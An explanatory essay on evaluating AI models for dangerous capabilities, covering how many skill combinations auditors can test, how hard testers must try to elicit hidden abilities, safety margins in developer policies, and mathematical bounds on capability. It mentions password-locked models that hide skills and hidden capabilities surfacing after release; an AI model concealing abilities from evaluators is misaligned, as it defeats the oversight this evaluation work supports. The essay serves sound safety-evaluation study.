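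Testers can take a random sample instead. If a model fails on all 300 randomly chosen sets of three skills, then with 95% confidence it can combine at most about 1% of the 161,700 possible sets with that prompt, which is still about 1,600 sets. Sampling therefore works well for measuring how widely a model can combine its skills, but it gives poor evidence that the model can't perform any dangerous combination. If only one set works, testers would have to try 95% of them, or 153,615, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

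### Whether this makes auditing hopeless

Nobody can test every combination, but auditors may not need to, because they can ignore combinations that would do no harm. If five of the 100 skills are hazardous, only 23,285 of the 161,700 sets of three include at least one of them, and 960 include two or more.

A list of hazardous skills would miss a harmful project that requires mostly ordinary skills, such as planning, persuasive writing and reading technical papers. Auditors can avoid this problem by starting from a particular harm and listing the tasks it would require, but they still have to think of the harm. METR designed its protocol to detect dangers from AI systems that act by themselves, and acknowledges that the protocol would miss a model with superhuman ability in one narrow science.

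Auditors can also rule out many combinations at once by showing that a model lacks a skill they all require. A model without ten of the 100 skills cannot do 44,220 of the sets. Testing the skills separately, with 300 trials each, takes only 30,000 trials, so auditors can put much more effort into each one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) uses similar reasoning. Some of OpenAI's tests can help rule out that a model has reached a danger threshold, but a high score on them does not establish that it has.

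This argument fails if something else can replace the missing skill. A model that multiplies badly can use a calculator, and one that lacks a fact can look it up. GPT-4 did much better on the word chase once it could write and run code. The user can also do the missing step or give it to another model. Auditors should therefore define a skill by its result, such as a correct product, and test whether the model can get that result with any help a user might have. If there are three ways to get the result, and auditors are 95% confident for each one that the model can't use it, they may be only 85% confident that the model can't use any of them.

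Some tasks require things that no prompt can supply or replace. OpenAI points out that a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is very hard to get. An argument based on such a barrier is more durable than one based on a gap in the model's skills, because better prompting can't remove the barrier.

Long chains of skills usually break, which is some reason for optimism. At 90% accuracy per step, a model completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but ten independent attempts with a reliable check raise the chance of success to 73%. Errors therefore offer real protection when a mistake is irreversible or nobody can tell whether the result is right, but little when attempts are easy to repeat and check.

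Finally, a person who wants to misuse a model has to find the right prompt. That could stop a lone amateur, who may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one and so can't improve the prompt by trial and error. It is less likely to prevent misuse when a model has many users, because one of them can find the prompt and share it. If each serious attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of finding the prompt, testers who make 1,000 attempts will find it about 1% of the time, while users who make a million attempts will almost certainly find it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models long after release.

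The difficulty of finding a prompt also offers no protection when the model writes its own instructions. An agent that plans its work and delegates parts of it to copies of itself is in effect searching for useful combinations of its skills.

These replies make it possible to audit a model for specific dangers, provided the auditors have looked hard enough for ways to bring out the necessary skills. None of them supports a general claim that the model has no other capabilities.

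### How hard testers must try

In its guidelines, METR tries to define a sufficient effort. It wants to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring testers to do all of that work. The model must at least be able to write out its reasoning, use a command line and see the results, and manage tasks too long for its context window. Testers improve the prompts, tools and training on a development set of tasks, then measure the model on a different set.

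They sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The harness cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the problem, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development tasks, but let failures on the final test stand |
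| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it on the final test, or fix it on the development tasks and let later failures stand |

METR counts a failure as spurious only if the same fix works for nearly all tasks, and as real if the model needs a hint specific to one task. A prompt that makes a model combine particular skills may be such a hint. If the model can combine them only with that hint, the combination would usually count as one it can't perform. The rule is reasonable because a detailed hint may supply the method, but a user who thinks of the hint will still get the result.

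METR calls these recommendations informed guesses. When it published them in March 2024, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method. It suggests some ways to check the procedure, such as trying it on a password-locked model, whose hidden skill the testers know about.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the main points of a checklist the institute's researchers use. They choose a baseline, run a small pilot study, fix obvious failures, give the model suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. These techniques include asking the model to divide a task into parts, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticize one another. The researchers also report methods that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

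The institute also considers who might misuse a model. An amateur may not know how to write a good prompt or judge the answer, while a well-funded group can afford to run many copies of a model that work together. Evaluators might learn enough about the amateur's chances from a test with one simple prompt, but little about the group's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires this comparison. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as better prompts, tools and harnesses, more computing power per answer, and fine-tuning. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test it with tools and software equivalent to those they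 expect its users to have.

The second of these minimum duties addresses a problem seen in the ARC-AGI-3 scores, where a plain harness missed much of what a model could do in its developer's own products. It is less useful for finding combinations of skills that nobody plans to use. The chapter doesn't specify how many prompts to try or how much fine-tuning to do, so the effort required depends on what counts as state of the art. Developers can also run lighter tests during a model's life that don't have to meet these standards.

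Developers report some of what they tried in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these reports. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, and pass@5 results (five attempts per question) in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

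Five attempts are better than one, but a model that answers a question correctly 45% of the time will still fail all five attempts in about one test out of 20. Testing many questions gives a more precise estimate of the model's average accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a different prompt would have worked.

### The access that testers need

Anyone who can use a model can vary the prompt, and most users can build a harness around the model. Fine-tuning the model or running a version without safeguards requires deeper access. METR asks testers to fine-tune a model at least for following instructions, using tools and working independently. If the model refuses to help with a dangerous task, a tester who can't remove the refusal may learn nothing about whether the model could have done it.

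The EU code requires developers to give testing teams adequate access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The teams also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

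METR's experience with OpenAI's o1 models suggests that such a period is not too long. METR could not fix the spurious failures in ten days, and small improvements to the harness were still raising performance substantially. It concluded that it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do.

The code also requires tests by qualified outsiders. A developer can skip them if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable.

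### Safety margins

Someone may later find a better prompt, so a developer can act before a model's measured score reaches the danger threshold. The safety margin between the score that triggers action and the danger threshold should depend on how much further elicitation could raise the score.

METR's protocol includes a score that makes such an adjustment possible. Testers group tasks by how long they take a person: 1–4 minutes, 4–15 minutes, 15–60 minutes, 1–4 hours, and so on, with each group about four times as long as the one before. They add up the model's average success rates in all the groups to get a level *L*, and then calculate

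time horizon = 4ᴸ minutes

In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10%, then zero for longer tasks. *L* is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If a better harness raised the 50% and 10% rates to 80% and 40%, *L* would be 3.94 and the horizon 3.9 hours. A developer who expects an improvement of this size would compare 3.9 hours with the danger threshold, even if its own test gave 1.7 hours.

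Testers must also declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance and that they consider the margin sufficient. Ideally, METR would have another team check this later by trying to raise the score.

The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, required the company to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped both rules in October 2024 because specific methods can become outdated and the science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It replaced them with general requirements to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further research would improve performance.

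The AI Security Institute's summary of research on elicitation puts the gains from elicitation techniques at the equivalent of five to twenty times as much training compute. If Anthropic's fixed sixfold buffer was a multiple of training compute, a single good technique could have used it up.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets no numerical margin and no rules for prompts, tools or fine-tuning. Anthropic instead promises to put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, and to publish its evidence and reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. This lets Anthropic adopt new methods quickly, but gives outsiders no fixed standard to hold it to. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a separate framework for meeting legal requirements, with a tiered system for evaluating capabilities.

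OpenAI is more explicit about the limits of testing. It treats one-time elicitation results as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. It adds what it calls appropriate safety margins but does not give their size. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the company also planned to combine cheap, frequent tests with rarer, more rigorous ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists further capability areas for which the company is still developing elicitation techniques.

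OpenAI applied its rule about uncertainty to Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The rule rightly places the burden of proof on showing that a dangerous capability is absent. But if prompts can combine skills in enough ways, a developer may never be able to rule out very much, so somebody still has to judge which possibilities are serious.

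Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Google has signed the EU code, so the code's standards for prompts, tools and fine-tuning also apply to its most advanced models.

METR's (2025) template for developers who follow the code includes appropriate safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The code itself requires a sufficiently wide margin when a developer treats a new model as similarly safe to an older one, a case that matters for composition. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the older one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities.

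This comparison could miss a new ability to combine skills. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a model that already knew every text function separately became much better at combining two of them after practising such pairs. A benchmark of single functions might have shown little change. The code partly guards against this by also requiring that the developer know of no difference between the models that could materially raise the risk. Training on combinations of skills could count as such a difference if the developer recognizes that it matters.

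### Generated combinations and effort curves

Tests could support more useful claims if they directly measured how well a model combines skills. Testers can write a program that draws skills at random, builds a task that needs all of them, and checks the answer. Skill-Mix did this for writing, and Xu and colleagues joined mathematics problems in a similar way for training. A tester could report, for example, that a model solved 620 of 1,000 tasks, each needing three randomly drawn skills, with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points.

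Reporting accuracy on each separate skill is also useful. If a model is 90% accurate on each of three independent skills, it should complete about 73% of tasks that combine all three. If it completes only 30%, it has trouble combining them. The program should also vary the order of the skills, because small transformers often failed when a familiar function appeared in an unfamiliar position.

Larger combinations can make such tests more efficient. A task that needs ten skills includes 120 different sets of three, so covering all 161,700 sets would take at least about 1,350 tasks. A success on one of these tasks is good evidence that the model can use its ten skills together. A failure is much less informative, because the model may still manage most of the 120 smaller combinations. Generated tests also need a list of skills, tasks that make sense and a way to check the answers, which are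 easier to provide for arithmetic than for scientific research.

Another proposal is to report scores at several levels of elicitation effort instead of giving one number. Suppose a model scores 20% after one hour of work on its prompts and tools, 35% after ten hours and 50% after 100. Each tenfold increase in effort adds 15 points, so 1,000 hours might bring it to 65%. If the danger threshold is 60%, the 50% score looks safe by itself, but the trend is worrying because more effort could push the model past the threshold. METR suggests measuring how its time horizon grows with elicitation effort, but describes this as future work.

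A model's score may level off as one kind of effort increases, then rise again with a different kind, so a plateau does not prove that the model has reached its limit. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose to 62.7% with more reasoning in one harness and stayed near 99% at every reasoning level in another. A useful report would therefore include separate curves for attempts, reasoning, prompt-writing, tools and fine-tuning.

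Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, explains why a curve that plots performance against reasoning alone can mislead. If two situations look identical to a model but require opposite answers, it can be right at most half the time on average, however long it thinks. For example, a model that doesn't know the date can't work out whether a shop is open today, but giving it a calendar removes that limit. More reasoning only helps a model make better use of the information and tools it has, while new information or a new tool can change what is possible.

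### Inner and outer bounds

Liu also proposes a way to bound a model's capability from above and below. The tester fixes a list of situations, the actions available in each, and a budget of tokens, time or money. Capability is then the set of behaviours the model can produce within that budget.

Suppose a test has only two questions, A and B, and the same set-up must handle both. With one prompt, the model gets A right 90% of the time and B 20% of the time. With another, it gets A right 30% of the time and B 80% of the time. A user who chooses between the prompts at random can get any result in between, such as 60% on A and 50% on B. These results form the inner bound, the range of performance that testers have shown the model can achieve.

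To find the outer bound, testers need to know the best scores any set-up could achieve. Suppose these are 90% on A alone, 80% on B alone, and 60% on a test that counts A and B equally. A set-up that scores 90% on A can then score at most 30% on B, because a higher score on B would raise the average above 60%.

The two bounds together give a forecast for a test that nobody has run. If A counts twice as much as B, the first prompt scores (2 × 90 + 20)/3, or about 67%. The outer bound allows at most (2 × 90 + 30)/3, or 70%. The model's best possible score therefore lies between 67% and 70%. Liu proves a general version, in which the range for a new test is at most

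*L* × √*a* × *δ*

where *L* is the largest possible penalty for a mistake, *a* is the number of actions, and *δ* is the distance between the inner and outer bounds.

The inner bound is based on observed successes, so it is sound if the measurements are accurate. The outer bound assumes that testers have found a nearly optimal way to run the model on each of their tests. Failing to find a better prompt does not prove that they have. If someone later finds a prompt that scores 75% on the equal-weight test, the 60% limit and the forecast based on it were wrong. Liu's method makes precise what follows from the assumption, but it still depends on the assumption being true.

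The number of tests needed is another obstacle. Liu proves a minimum number that any method of a certain kind needs in the worst case. Halving a small error multiplies this minimum by about 23 with ten yes-or-no situations, and by about 800 trillion with 100. The forecasts also cover only new ways of scoring the listed situations, so they don't cover a new combination of skills unless the tester included it from the start.

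For situations outside the list, Liu gives a separate result in a simple case with two possible actions. If testers can run *m* exact tests, the worst-case average error in their picture of the model's behaviour is

½ × (share of use outside the *m* most common situations)

Without any tests, evaluators could keep their error to at most 50 percentage points by assuming a 50% chance of each action. If the 161,700 sets of three skills are equally common, 1,000 tests reduce this limit only to 49.7 points. If the 1,000 most common situations make up 95% of use, testing those reduces it to 2.5 points.

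The calculation is too pessimistic for a model with a general ability to combine skills, because it assumes that results in one situation give no information about any other. It can also be too optimistic, because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. A dangerous combination that appears in one request in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error, even if the testers are completely wrong about it.
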